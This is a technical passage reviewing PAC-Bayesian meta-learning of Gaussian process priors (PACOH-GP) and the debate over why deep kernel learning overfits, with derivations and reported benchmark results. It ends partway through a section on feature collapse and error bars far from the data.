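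*More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms* (2024) credits the first bounds of this kind to Pentina and Lampert (2014), and notes that many practical meta-learning methods fall outside them. The early bounds required bounded losses, which excludes the Gaussian log-likelihood because squared error has no upper limit. They also left the posterior for each task unspecified. *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory* (2017), by Amit and Meir, turned such a bound into a training objective for neural networks. Minimising this objective is a nested problem, because the quality of a prior depends on the posterior for every training task, each posterior requires its own optimisation, and all the posteriors change whenever the prior does.

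Using the Gibbs posterior on every task removes the inner optimisation. For $T$ tasks with $n$ points each, the earlier identity replaces each task's loss and divergence with $-\ln Z_b(S_i,P)$, where $S_i$ is the data set of task $i$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{transfer error} \;\le\; -\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^T\frac1b\,\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{Q}}\big[\ln Z_b(S_i,P)\big] + \Big(\frac1\lambda+\frac1{Tb}\Big)\mathrm{KL}[\mathcal{Q}\,\|\,\mathcal{P}] + C.$$

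$\lambda$ plays the same role for tasks as $b$ does for points. The constant $C$ does not depend on $\mathcal{Q}$, so it can be ignored during training. With a GP, $\ln Z_b$ can be computed exactly, using one matrix factorisation per task for each candidate prior.

Bayesian neural networks, which put a distribution on the weights of a network that predicts the output directly, have no such formula. Rothfuss and colleagues estimated $Z$ by drawing $S$ networks $h_1,\dots,h_S$ from the prior:

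$$\ln\tilde Z = \ln\Big(\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S} e^{-bL(h_s)}\Big).$$

The estimate is too low on average, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Suppose half the networks in a prior have $bL(h)=10$ and half have 20. The true $\ln Z$ is −10.7, while the estimate averages −15 with one sampled network and −11.0 with five, which is how many they used. The error makes the bound looser but leaves it valid in expectation. With one sampled network, the objective also no longer depends on which points belong to which task.

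The sampled version still scales better than nested optimisation. Its memory and time requirements stayed constant as the number of tasks increased, while those of Amit and Meir's method grew linearly and became prohibitive with fewer than 100 tasks.

### The optimal hyper-posterior

The new bound again has the form of an expected loss plus a divergence, so the best hyper-posterior is another Gibbs distribution:

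$$\mathcal{Q}^*(P) \;\propto\; \mathcal{P}(P)\,\exp\Big(\frac{\lambda}{Tb+\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^T\ln Z_b(S_i,P)\Big).$$

For GPs, Rothfuss and colleagues set $\lambda=T$ and $b=n$, which makes the factor in front of the sum $1/(n+1)$. Each task therefore contributes roughly its log marginal likelihood per output, so a task with 1,000 points counts about as much as one with ten.

An ordinary hierarchical Bayesian model would have a factor of one, which would make it far more confident about which prior is better. Suppose there are five tasks with 200 points each, and one prior beats another in log marginal likelihood by 0.1 per output, or 100 in total. The hierarchical model would favour the better prior by a ratio of $e^{100}$, which amounts to certainty. Under the optimal hyper-posterior the ratio is $e^{100/201}$, or 1.6. That seems sensibly cautious after seeing only five functions, and it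 keeps some weight on a range of priors.

The caution matters less if one keeps only the most probable prior. When all tasks have the same size, multiplying the log of the hyper-posterior by $n+1$ gives the hierarchical model's objective with a hyper-prior penalty $n+1$ times as strong. Tuning the strength of the penalty could therefore lead to the same prior with either objective.

### PACOH-GP

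The GP version, PACOH-GP, uses two neural networks, each with four layers of 32 units and tanh activations. One is the mean function and the other is the feature map $g$ of a deep kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \tfrac12\exp\big(-|g(x)-g(x')|^2\big).$$

Written this way, the kernel has a fixed signal variance of ½. The feature network can change how quickly the correlation falls with distance, but the predictive standard deviation still returns to 0.71 far from the data in feature space.

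The hyper-prior on every weight and bias $\phi$ is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma_{\mathcal{P}}^2$. Its logarithm is $-|\phi|^2/2\sigma_{\mathcal{P}}^2$ plus a constant, so it penalizes large weights. Unlike the complexity penalty in the marginal likelihood, this penalty also applies to the mean function.

Small weights make functions simpler without making error bars wider. If every weight in the feature network were zero, all inputs would have the same features, and every function in the prior would differ from the mean function by a constant. One accurate measurement would then remove nearly all uncertainty everywhere. This may partly explain why later work found PACOH overconfident away from the data.

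The exact hyper-posterior over thousands of weights is intractable, so Rothfuss and colleagues represented it by ten complete sets of weights, $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_{10}$, called particles. They start as random draws from the hyper-prior and move by Stein variational gradient descent:

$$\phi_k \leftarrow \phi_k + \frac{\eta}{10}\sum_{l=1}^{10}\Big[\kappa(\phi_l,\phi_k)\,\nabla_{\phi_l}\ln\mathcal{Q}^*(\phi_l) + \nabla_{\phi_l}\kappa(\phi_l,\phi_k)\Big].$$

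Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\kappa$ is a squared-exponential kernel that measures how close two particles are. The gradient of $\ln\mathcal{Q}^*$ moves particles towards more probable priors, and the gradient of $\kappa$ pushes them apart so they don't all end up at the same prior. Computing the gradient of $\ln\mathcal{Q}^*$ requires only the closed-form marginal likelihoods and the weight penalty, because the constant that normalises the hyper-posterior drops out.

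On a new task, each of the ten priors gives an ordinary GP posterior, and the final prediction is their equally weighted mixture. Its variance is the average of the ten variances plus the variance of the ten means. If there were two priors, with predictions of 1 and 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 each, the mixture would have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.12. The error bar includes some uncertainty about the prior, which a single GP leaves out. Its width also depends on the measured outputs, because they determine how much the means differ.

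### The limits of the guarantee

The bound covers only the average loss on new tasks from the same source as the training tasks, and it requires the data points within each task to be independent. Two of the real data sets in the experiments below violate that requirement. The laser readings came from an optimiser that chose each setting based on earlier results, and the temperature readings formed a time series.

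The log-likelihood is unbounded, so the proof assumes instead that the losses have tails no heavier than a gamma distribution's. This condition can be restrictive. For a GP whose functions are all constant, with correctly specified Gaussian noise and $b=n$, the term $\Psi$ in the single-task bound is finite only if the prior variance is below $2\sigma_n^2/n$. With 20 points and a noise variance of 0.1, that limit is 0.01. Most users would choose a wider prior, which makes the bound infinite.

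Even with bounded losses, the settings $\lambda=T$ and $b=n$ leave a permanent gap between the bound and the transfer error. For losses in a range of width $w$,

$$C = \Big(\frac{\lambda}{8T}+\frac{b}{8n}\Big)w^2 + \frac{1}{\sqrt T}\ln\frac1\delta,$$

and the first part stays at $w^2/4$ however many tasks and points there are. With $\lambda=\sqrt T$ and $b=\sqrt n$ the gap vanishes in the limit, but the penalty on the hyper-posterior is heavier. For 100 tasks of 100 points, the factor in front of the divergence rises from 0.010 to 0.101.

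A low transfer error does not imply correct coverage either. The bound averages the loss of functions drawn one at a time from the posterior. For a GP this average is

$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma_n^2) + \frac{(y_*-\mu(x_*))^2 + v(x_*)}{2\sigma_n^2},$$

which always falls when the epistemic variance $v(x_*)$ falls. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the prediction misses by 2. With $v=3$ the average loss is 4.42, and with $v=0$ it is 2.92. The ordinary log score of the full predictive distribution ranks them the other way round, at 2.11 and 2.92. The average loss is never below the log score, so a bound on one also limits the other, but it does not reward an honest error bar.

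Rothfuss, Josifoski and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning via the PAC-Optimal Hyper-Posterior*, extended the theory and asked when learning a prior gives a better guarantee than treating each task alone. For a fair comparison, the single-task learner draws its priors from the same hyper-prior and never updates it. The PACOH bound is then at least as tight as the single-task bound. Its advantage is greatest when the hyper-prior is vague, there are many tasks and each task has few data points. If the hyper-prior puts all its weight on one prior, there is no prior left to learn and the two bounds are equal.

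The advantage can grow slowly with the number of tasks. Suppose the hyper-prior gives equal weight to two priors, each task has 100 points, and one prior's $-\ln Z_b/b$ is 0.2 lower on every task. The largest possible gain over picking a prior at random is then 0.1. With $\lambda=\sqrt T$ and $b=\sqrt n$, the bound improves by 0.024 for 25 tasks, 0.043 for 100 and 0.093 for 10,000.

Rothfuss, Josifoski and colleagues also evaluated the bounds numerically in simple models. In linear regression with ten inputs and five points per task, a vague hyper-prior gave a provable improvement with only 10 to 20 tasks. In a two-input classification problem, also with five points per task, their bound on the error rate fell below 1 once there were more than 32 tasks, while Amit and Meir's bound never did. These results compare upper bounds, so the actual errors need not differ by the same amounts.

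For neural networks, they expected the bounds to be vacuous, or too loose to exclude anything. They also acknowledged that the guarantees for the optimal hyper-posterior do not formally hold for algorithms that only approximate it. Ten particles are an extreme case, because any finite set of points has infinite divergence from a Gaussian. The objective is derived from the theory, but only experiments can show whether it works with neural networks.

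### Results in five environments

Rothfuss and colleagues compared PACOH-GP with a plain squared-exponential GP and with Fortuin and colleagues' unregularised prior on synthetic and real data. Every function in the synthetic Cauchy environment is the same pair of smooth bumps plus a random draw from a GP, so a learned mean and kernel suit it well. For SwissFEL, an X-ray laser, the model predicts pulse energy from 12 machine settings. The two Physionet environments contain intensive-care patients' scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale (GCS) and their haematocrit (HCT). For the Berkeley sensors, the model predicts the next temperature from the last ten.

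| Environment | Tasks × points | RMSE, plain GP | RMSE, unregularised | RMSE, PACOH-GP | Calibration error, plain GP | Calibration error, unregularised | Calibration error, PACOH-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy | 20 × 20 | 0.275 | 0.216 | 0.209 | 0.087 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| SwissFEL | 5 × 200 | 0.876 | 0.974 | 0.376 | 0.135 | 0.096 | 0.038 |
| Physionet-GCS | 100 × 4–24 | 2.240 | 1.654 | 1.498 | 0.268 | 0.277 | 0.262 |
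| Physionet-HCT | 100 × 4–24 | 2.768 | 2.634 | 2.361 | 0.277 | 0.305 | 0.296 |
| Berkeley | 36 × 288 | 0.276 | 0.058 | 0.065 | 0.119 | 0.153 | 0.098 |

RMSE is the root-mean-square error, and the calibration errors use 20 confidence levels. PACOH-GP was more accurate than the plain GP in every environment and better calibrated in four, but the plain GP was better calibrated on Physionet-HCT. PACOH-GP's advantage was largest on SwissFEL, which had the fewest tasks. On Berkeley, the unregularised prior was slightly more accurate than PACOH-GP.

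The Physionet calibration errors are all poor. A model with error bars of zero width would score about 0.25 if half the outcomes fell on each side of its predictions, and so would a model with extremely wide ones. None of the three GPs did better than that on either measurement. Chance may explain part of the error, because the patients had few measurements. A perfect model would average about 0.14 if the error were computed patient by patient, with five test points each. The difference between 0.277 and 0.296 is little help in deciding which error bars a doctor should prefer.

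The SwissFEL result looks more convincing, since the difference between 0.096 and 0.038 is several times the variation between runs. But the five runs differed only in random seed and used the same five training tasks and four test tasks, so a different split of the nine laser sessions might have changed the ranking. Rothfuss and colleagues also tuned each method's settings on a separate set of validation tasks. The training and test sets account for all nine laser sessions and all 46 Berkeley sensors, so it is unclear where the validation tasks for these two environments came from.

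Rothfuss, Josifoski and colleagues later added a version with a single particle, which helps to separate the effect of the hyper-prior from that of averaging over priors. On SwissFEL, the calibration error fell from 0.096 with the unregularised prior to 0.055 with one particle and 0.038 with ten. On Berkeley, it was 0.153 with the unregularised prior, 0.155 with one particle and 0.098 with ten. Penalising the weights was therefore not always enough to correct the error bars.

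A third version replaced the particles with a Gaussian distribution over the weights. Its calibration was similar, at 0.046 on SwissFEL and 0.089 on Berkeley, but on Physionet-HCT its prediction error of 2.695 was higher than the unregularised prior's. The hyper-prior had dominated training because the gradients were noisy, so Rothfuss, Josifoski and colleagues had to reduce the hyper-prior's weight below its theoretical value to get good results.

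Bayesian neural networks with a PACOH prior were better calibrated than PACOH-GP in three environments, with calibration errors of 0.046 on Cauchy, 0.027 on SwissFEL and 0.067 on Berkeley. Rothfuss and colleagues also used these networks to search for peptides that bind to an immune-system protein, a step in vaccine design. They learned the prior from five genetic variants of the protein and tested it on the most dissimilar variant, with 813 candidate peptides. The search came close to the best candidate in under ten trials, well ahead of a GP. That GP had a linear kernel and learned only a constant mean and a variance from the other variants, so the comparison does not show how PACOH-GP would have done.

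### Overfitting with fewer than 100 tasks

As described earlier, the unregularised prior overfitted with fewer than about 100 tasks, both in the Cauchy environment and in a family of sloping sine waves. In both, PACOH-GP had almost the same prediction error on its training tasks as on new ones. Its error on new tasks was lower than the unregularised prior's throughout, though the difference shrank as the number of tasks grew. This comparison used the single-particle version of PACOH-GP, so the improvement came from the penalty on the weights and not from averaging over priors. It measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the error bars overfit in the same way.

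Rothfuss and colleagues suspected that the complexity penalty in the marginal likelihood prevents overfitting only when the family of priors is narrow, such as a squared-exponential kernel with an adjustable length scale and signal variance. They thought the penalty could be too weak when both the mean and the kernel are neural networks. Their experiments are consistent with this suspicion but do not isolate the cause, because the unregularised prior also had a free mean function, which the penalty does not cover. Testing whether the penalty also fails for a flexible kernel would require holding the mean fixed and training only the kernel.

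## The dispute over overfitting, 2021 to 2025

In 2021, Ober and colleagues kept the mean function at zero and trained only a deep kernel, so an unpenalised mean could not cause any overfitting. In their simplest experiment, the model still overfitted, and did so more than the same neural network without a GP. They attributed the overfitting to the complexity penalty itself. In 2025, the four researchers who named deep kernel learning replied that this explanation contains a mistake.

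### Two hundred points on a line

The data set comes from a 2006 paper by Snelson and Ghahramani and has 200 points with one input each. The feature map has hidden layers of 100 and 50 units and two outputs, for a total of 5,352 weights and biases, or about 27 per data point. A squared-exponential kernel acts on the two features. Ober and colleagues trained all the parameters together on the exact marginal likelihood for 10,000 steps, with no penalty on the weights.

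A GP with a squared-exponential kernel gave a smooth curve that suited the data. The DKL curve was jagged and veered wildly outside the range of the training inputs. Ober and colleagues then replaced the GP with an ordinary output layer and trained the network on squared error, with the same learning rate and number of steps. This network overfitted slightly, but less than DKL. They compared the models using plotted curves, without test scores.

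Training was also unstable. The marginal likelihood dropped sharply many times during each run, and five random starts ended at different values. A lower learning rate helped only slightly. On a smaller subset of the same data, DKL overfitted much more.

The plots of prior correlation suggested a cause. Under the trained deep kernel, the correlation with a chosen input stayed close to one across the whole range, instead of falling off on both sides in a bell shape as it does under the ordinary kernel. A run that ended with less correlation also had a lower marginal likelihood.

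A prior with such high correlations can still allow a jagged curve if the signal variance is large. The standard deviation of the difference between two function values is $\sigma_f\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, where $\sigma_f^2$ is the signal variance and $\rho$ is the correlation between the values. With $\sigma_f = 10$ and $\rho = 0.995$, it is 1.

### Why the data-fit term ends at $-n/2$

Ober and colleagues explained the high correlations with a short proof. Suppose the kernel is a signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ times another kernel $\hat k$, and training can adjust both the signal variance and the noise variance. Write $\nu = \sigma_n^2/\sigma_f^2$ for their ratio and $R = \hat K + \nu I$, so that $C = \sigma_f^2 R$. The signal variance is now the overall scale $s$ from the earlier discussion of mean functions. With a mean function of zero, setting the slope of the log marginal likelihood in $\sigma_f^2$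 to zero gives the same formula for the best value:

$$\hat\sigma_f^2 = \frac{\mathbf{y}^\top R^{-1}\mathbf{y}}{n}.$$

The data-fit term is $-\mathbf{y}^\top R^{-1}\mathbf{y}/2\sigma_f^2$, so at this value it equals $-n/2$ for any outputs and any kernel. In the runs with 200 points, the term did settle near −100.

A data-fit term of $-n/2$ is not itself a sign of overfitting. Outputs drawn from a GP with known hyperparameters would average the same value. But it does mean that two fully trained kernels can differ in marginal likelihood only through the determinant, which has two parts:

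$$\tfrac12\log|C| = \tfrac n2\log\sigma_f^2 + \tfrac12\log|R|.$$

Ober and colleagues argued that training can do little to reduce the first part, because a smaller signal variance would spoil the fit. Training therefore lowers the complexity penalty mainly by reducing $|R|$, for example by making the points more correlated. A kernel with a single length scale can only raise all the correlations together, whereas a network with thousands of weights can raise them with little damage to the fit. On this account, the complexity penalty favors correlation among all the points, including unrelated ones.

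### Better objectives, worse predictions

If that is right, a higher marginal likelihood should not reliably mean better predictions. Ober and colleagues checked this on five UCI data sets, splitting each 20 times into 90% training and 10% test data. They trained DKL on all the data at every step (full batch) and, separately, on random batches of 32 or 100 examples (minibatch). Full-batch training on the two small sets, Boston and Energy, used the exact marginal likelihood, and the other DKL runs used the variational bound. All the deep models had a small penalty on large weights.

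The objectives and log-likelihoods below are per data point, and the outputs are normalised so that always predicting the average gives an error of about 1.

| Data set | Objective, full batch | Objective, minibatch | Test error, full batch | Test error, minibatch | Test log-likelihood, full batch | Test log-likelihood, minibatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.47 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.35 | −67.55 | −1.12 |
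| Energy | 3.01 | 1.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −2.63 | 1.22 |
| Kin40K | 1.41 | 2.62 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.33 | 1.73 |
| Power | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Protein | −0.32 | −0.35 | 0.59 | 0.57 | −1.86 | −1.29 |

On Boston, full-batch training had a much higher objective and far worse error bars. Its test log-likelihood implies that the root-mean-square test error was more than eleven times the stated standard deviation. The marginal likelihood is a product of predictions, each of one training output given the ones before it. If the data-fit term was at its optimum, an objective of 2.47 per point means that the typical stated standard deviation of those predictions was about 0.02. The errors on new data were twenty times as large. The model seemed to predict the training outputs so accurately only because training had fitted the prior to all of them.

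On Boston and Energy, one version's objective is an exact marginal likelihood and the other's is a lower bound, which would be lower even with identical weights, so the two are not strictly comparable. Power and Protein give a fairer comparison because both versions used the bound. On both datasets the version with the higher bound had the worse log-likelihood, though on Protein the bounds differed by only 0.03.

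On Kin40K, by contrast, minibatch training had both the higher bound and the better predictions. Ober and colleagues suggest this is because the data set has little noise and is easy for a deep model. Another likely reason is that full-batch training stopped after 8,000 steps there, compared with about 58,000 for minibatch training, and may not have converged.

The results support only a limited version of the claim that DKL can overfit more than an ordinary network. With full batches, DKL had a worse test log-likelihood than the network on Energy, Power and Protein, but a better one on Boston (−67.55 against −132.41) and Kin40K. A plain GP with a squared-exponential kernel on the raw inputs had a better log-likelihood than any of the deep models, including minibatch DKL, on Boston (−0.33) and Protein (−1.00).

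Ober and colleagues concluded that DKL's good results come mostly from training on minibatches. Random batches make the gradient noisy, which is known to help ordinary networks generalise. The noise may help DKL more because a fit that depends on precise correlations among all the points is hard to maintain when each step uses only a few of them.

*Gaussian Process Inference Using Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) studies training on minibatch gradients of the marginal likelihood. These gradients are noisy, and they are also biased because each batch leaves out its correlations with the other points. For the simpler squared-exponential and Matérn kernels, the paper proves that training with large enough batches still converges to a stationary point of the full objective and approximately recovers the noise variance.

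### Changing the batch size

A more direct test is to change the amount of noise. Ober and colleagues used UTKFace, which contains 23,708 photographs of faces labelled with age. They trained on 20,000 of them, using a standard image network (ResNet-18) that reduced each photograph to ten features. They first trained the network on squared error, then fitted a GP to its frozen features, and finally trained the network and GP jointly on the variational bound. As a control, they gave the ordinary network the same extra training.

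Raising the batch size from 100 to 200 halves the variance of the gradient noise:

| Model | Batch size | Bound | Test error | Test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 100 | 1.03 | 0.38 | −4.74 ± 1.35 |
| Joint training | 200 | 1.43 | 0.34 | −10.43 ± 2.94 |
| GP on frozen features | 100 | 1.05 | 0.31 | −7.55 ± 3.42 |
| GP on frozen features | 200 | 0.75 | 0.23 | −5.36 ± 4.78 |
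| Network alone | 100 | – | 0.41 | −53.72 ± 1.71 |
| Network alone | 200 | – | 0.39 | −48.48 ± 2.07 |

With joint training, the larger batch improved the bound and brought the predictions closer to the true ages, but it made the error bars less trustworthy and the log-likelihood much worse. A user who checked only the test error would have preferred the model with the worse error bars. The ordinary network's scores hardly changed, so training the GP and the network together caused the decline in log-likelihood.

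These figures are averages over three runs, and the two log-likelihoods for joint training differ by less than two standard errors. Ober and colleagues got a clearer result when they randomly cropped and mirrored the photographs during training. The larger batch then raised the bound from 0.14 to 0.45, left the test error at 0.35, and lowered the log-likelihood from −0.76 to −1.55, a difference of more than four standard errors. On the ten-class CIFAR-10 photographs, increasing the batch size from 100 to 500 lowered the log-likelihood from −1.13 to −1.45, while accuracy stayed at 79%.

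Whether joint training helped also depended on the batch size. With batches of 100, joint training gave a better log-likelihood than frozen features on UTKFace and about the same on CIFAR-10. With the larger batches, frozen features were better on both. These results fit the 2016 experiments, in which joint training on minibatches beat frozen features. But the user also has to tune the batch size on held-out data, and the marginal likelihood was supposed to make such tuning unnecessary.

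### Averaging over the weights

If maximising over the weights causes the overfitting, averaging over them should prevent it. Ober and colleagues returned to the 200 points, put a Gaussian prior with variance 1 on each weight, and sampled the weights and other hyperparameters together using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), also called hybrid Monte Carlo. They discarded the first 10,000 samples and kept every tenth one from the next 1,000.

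The jagged curve disappeared, and the error bars beyond the data became even wider than those of the plain GP. There was no overfitting on the smaller subset of the data either. Averaging over the weights applies the Occam factor that was missing under maximisation. A finely tuned set of weights may have a very high marginal likelihood, but it occupies so little of the prior's volume that it contributes little to the average.

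HMC uses all the data at every step, which is too slow for thousands of photographs. Ober and colleagues therefore used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise to minibatch gradients so that the weights keep moving among plausible values instead of converging. They sampled about 50 sets of weights and averaged the predictions. On UTKFace, the test log-likelihood rose from −4.74 with joint training to 0.42 with SGLD, and the error fell from 0.38 to 0.16.

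The GP contributed little to this improvement. When Ober and colleagues sampled the ordinary network's weights in the same way, its log-likelihood rose from −48.73 to 0.39, and its error was also 0.16. The GP mattered more on CIFAR-10, where the sampled GP model had a log-likelihood of −1.11, against −1.89 for the sampled network. But joint training had already brought the GP model to −1.13, so sampling barely improved it.

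Sampling also removes one of DKL's advantages, that a prediction takes only one pass through one network. With 50 samples, a prediction takes 50 passes, and the user must store 50 networks. Ober and colleagues did not report how often the regression intervals contained the true output, so the higher log-likelihoods do not establish that the 95% intervals contained the true age 95% of the time.

### The data-fit term returns

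In September 2025, Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, accepted the proof but not the conclusion. The best signal variance is not a constant. It depends on the outputs and, through $R$, on every other hyperparameter, including the network's weights. Substituting it into the log marginal likelihood, as before with mean functions, leaves two terms and a constant. The two terms are

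$$-\frac n2\log\!\Big(\frac{\mathbf{y}^\top R^{-1}\mathbf{y}}{n}\Big) - \frac12\log|R|.$$

The quadratic form that measured the fit remains, but inside a logarithm. If the kernel correlates points whose outputs differ, the quadratic form grows, which lowers the likelihood.

Wilson and colleagues also argue that if only the determinant mattered, fitting an ordinary squared-exponential kernel would always give a huge length scale and an almost straight curve. In practice this does not happen, even with noise-free data.

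Karvonen and Oates (2022) give independent mathematical support for this point in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*. For noise-free data and a class of kernels that includes the Matérn family, they proved that if the signal variance is fixed, the maximum-likelihood length scale is finite unless all the outputs differ from the mean function by the same constant. As the length scale grows, the quadratic form, which measures fit, increases like a power of it, while the log-determinant falls only logarithmically, so the quadratic form eventually dominates.

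The exception is when the outputs all differ from the mean function by the same constant. The best length scale is then infinite, even when the signal variance is free, and the predicted variance goes to zero everywhere, possibly after only two observations. With ordinary kernels, fitting the data may also not prevent too long a length scale when data are few. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022), which Wilson co-wrote, reports an experiment with 100 data sets drawn from a GP with a length scale of 4. On average, maximizing the marginal likelihood gave too long a length scale, especially with fewer than 20 points.

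Wilson and colleagues describe the key oversight as the implication that $\hat\sigma_f^2$ is fixed. That is a little harsh, because the 2021 proof includes the formula for $\hat\sigma_f^2$, and Ober and colleagues did say that reducing the signal variance would harm the fit. However, they did not trace how correlation affects the signal variance. The main disagreement is over how strongly the fit limits correlation when the kernel is very flexible.

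### Both arguments on two outputs

The earlier example with two observations makes the disagreement concrete. Keep the noise ratio at $\nu = 0.1$, but now let the signal variance take its best value for each prior correlation $r$:

| Outputs | $r$ | Best $\sigma_f^2$ | Data-fit term | $-\log\hat\sigma_f^2$ | $-\tfrac12\log\lvert R\rvert$ | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.8) | 0 | 0.75 | −1 | +0.29 | −0.10 | −2.64 |
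| (1, 0.8) | 0.9 | 0.46 | −1 | +0.79 | +0.46 | −1.59 |
| (1, −0.8) | 0 | 0.75 | −1 | +0.29 | −0.10 | −2.64 |
| (1, −0.8) | 0.9 | 4.06 | −1 | −1.40 | +0.46 | −3.78 |

The data-fit term is −1 in every row, as the proof requires for two points. Raising the correlation to 0.9 improves the determinant term for $R$ by 0.55 whether or not the outputs agree, which is the gain that Ober and colleagues described. But when the outputs disagree, the signal variance has to rise from 0.75 to 4.06 to make them plausible. The higher variance subtracts 1.69, so the total falls by 1.14. Wilson and colleagues are therefore right that the fit still restrains correlation.

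Freeing the signal variance weakens this restraint, though. Correlating the two disagreeing outputs divided the marginal likelihood by about 16 when the signal variance was fixed at 1, but divides it by only 3.1 when the signal variance is free. A larger signal variance absorbs most of the misfit, because the quadratic form now enters the log marginal likelihood only through its logarithm.

### A network that satisfies both terms

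With a flexible feature map, training can increase correlation and improve the fit at the same time. Suppose inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 have outputs 1, −0.8, 0.8 and −1, which are pure noise around zero. A network with a zigzag response can place inputs 1 and 3 close together in feature space, and inputs 2 and 4 close together but far from the first pair. If the correlation is 0.9 within each pair and 0 between the pairs, each pair behaves like the outputs that agree in the table. The log marginal likelihood is then −3.18, compared with −5.28 without any correlation. Both the determinant and the data-fit term that Wilson and colleagues restored have improved.

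A squared-exponential kernel on the raw inputs cannot do this, because it always gives neighbouring inputs a higher correlation than inputs two steps apart. The network can, but its error bars become less reliable. For a new measurement at input 1, the fitted model predicts 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.28. If the outputs are really noise around zero with variance 0.82, the model's 95% interval would contain only 29% of new measurements there.

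An extreme case shows that the restored term cannot guarantee an upper limit on the likelihood. Use a linear base kernel and a network with a single feature that equals the observed output at every training input. Then $\hat K = \mathbf{y}\mathbf{y}^\top$, and

$$\mathbf{y}^\top R^{-1}\mathbf{y} = \frac{|\mathbf{y}|^2}{|\mathbf{y}|^2+\nu}, \qquad |R| = \nu^{\,n-1}\big(|\mathbf{y}|^2+\nu\big).$$

As the noise ratio $\nu$ goes to zero, the quadratic form stays below 1 while the determinant approaches zero, so the log marginal likelihood grows without limit. This prior is close to the "Sure Thing" hypothesis that MacKay discussed, because every function in it is a multiple of one curve through the data.

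A squared-exponential base kernel can come close to this. If the signal variance is very large and the length scale even larger, functions drawn from the prior are almost linear in the features, and nearly all correlations are close to one. This may have happened with the 200 points, where the correlations were high and the curve was jagged, but this is a guess because the published plots do not show the learned features.

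Whether training finds such weights depends on the starting point, the optimiser, the gradient noise and the number of steps. Algebra cannot show whether it does, and Wilson and colleagues reported no new experiment. Their correction also does not change the 2021 measurements, since the test scores do not depend on how they are explained. The 2021 training curves cannot answer the question either, because Ober and colleagues plotted the determinant of $C$ as a whole. Recording $\log\hat\sigma_f^2$ and $\log|R|$ separately during training would show how much of the gain came from correlation and how much from a better fit.

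### Advice on training

The two groups are closer in their practical advice. Wilson and colleagues agree that DKL can overfit and that results depend on training details. They suggest pretraining the network and then freezing or fine-tuning it, averaging over the weights, penalising large weights, or using a conditional marginal likelihood, which scores part of the data given the rest. They dispute that minibatches are often necessary, saying that full-batch training regularly works well, even on small data sets.

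They cite *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (2023) for this, which Wilson also co-wrote. The study offers only limited support for learned features. On high-dimensional problems, it found the features learned by DKL less valuable than a strong prior from an infinitely wide network, which learns no features.

Wilson and colleagues also point out that variational autoencoders use the marginal likelihood to train networks with millions of weights. A variational autoencoder learns to generate data, such as images, from a few hidden variables. But each image has its own hidden variables, so the objective sums a separate marginal likelihood for each image. Training one is therefore closer to learning a GP prior from thousands of tasks than to training a deep kernel on one data set, which contains a single example of a function.

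Penalising the weights may not help much in a standard deep kernel. Ober (2022) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, that the penalty makes the network shrink its features, but the GP can undo this by shrinking its length scales. If every feature and every length scale halves, the kernel stays the same. The UCI models overfitted despite a weight penalty, although the penalty was small. In PACOH-GP, the kernel's length scale is fixed, so the GP cannot undo the shrinkage this way, which may be partly why a weight penalty worked there.

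Ober also connected the high correlations with feature collapse, in which the network maps different inputs to nearly the same features. If the training points all lie close together in feature space, they are highly correlated, and a test point far from the data may land among them and get a narrow error bar. He thought constraining the distances between features would make it harder for training to correlate all the points, but left open whether other kinds of failure would remain.

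### Since the reply

Ober and colleagues appear not to have answered the reply by December 2026, and researchers who use deep kernels still cite the 2021 account. *DTI-GP* (2025), which models how drugs interact with proteins, came out three months after the reply and still attributes overfitting in DKL to excessive correlation. It uses ready-made descriptions of the molecules and proteins instead of learning all the features within the GP, and relies on minibatches for regularisation. *Deep Kernel Learning for Stratifying Glaucoma Trajectories* (2026) also recommends minibatches and additional regularisation. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) focuses more on overconfidence on new inputs, and limits how sharply the network's features can change.

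A broader study from August 2026 suggests that GPs with standard kernels can overfit too. In *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization*, Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran 3,170 simulations and concluded that GPs are less robust to overfitting than people presume. They note that as data accumulate, the objective for a squared-exponential kernel becomes closer to convex, with fewer poor local optima to trap the optimiser, but warn that this finding does not readily transfer to deep kernels. Their remedy was to improve the optimisation and choose among several standard kernels, which avoids training a feature map.

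## Lost distances and distribution shift, 2020 to 2026

With a squared-exponential kernel on the raw inputs, the error bars always widen far from the data. A deep kernel can lose this property through feature collapse, in which the network maps an unfamiliar input close to training points in feature space. Since 2020, researchers have tried to prevent feature collapse by limiting how much the network can shrink or stretch distances between inputs.

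### Error bars far from the data

In a Gaussian process with signal variance 1 and noise variance 0.1, two training points have function values with a prior correlation of 0.9. Under a squared-exponential kernel on the raw inputs, the posterior variance of $f$ at a new input far from both is 1, the same as its prior variance.

Under a deep kernel, the variance depends on where the network places the new input. If its features are far from those of both training points, the variance is again 1. If the network maps it exactly onto the features of the first point, then $\mathbf{k}_* = (1,\, 0.9)$ and

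$$v = 1 - \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1.1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0.9\end{pmatrix} = 1 - 0.93 = 0.07.$$

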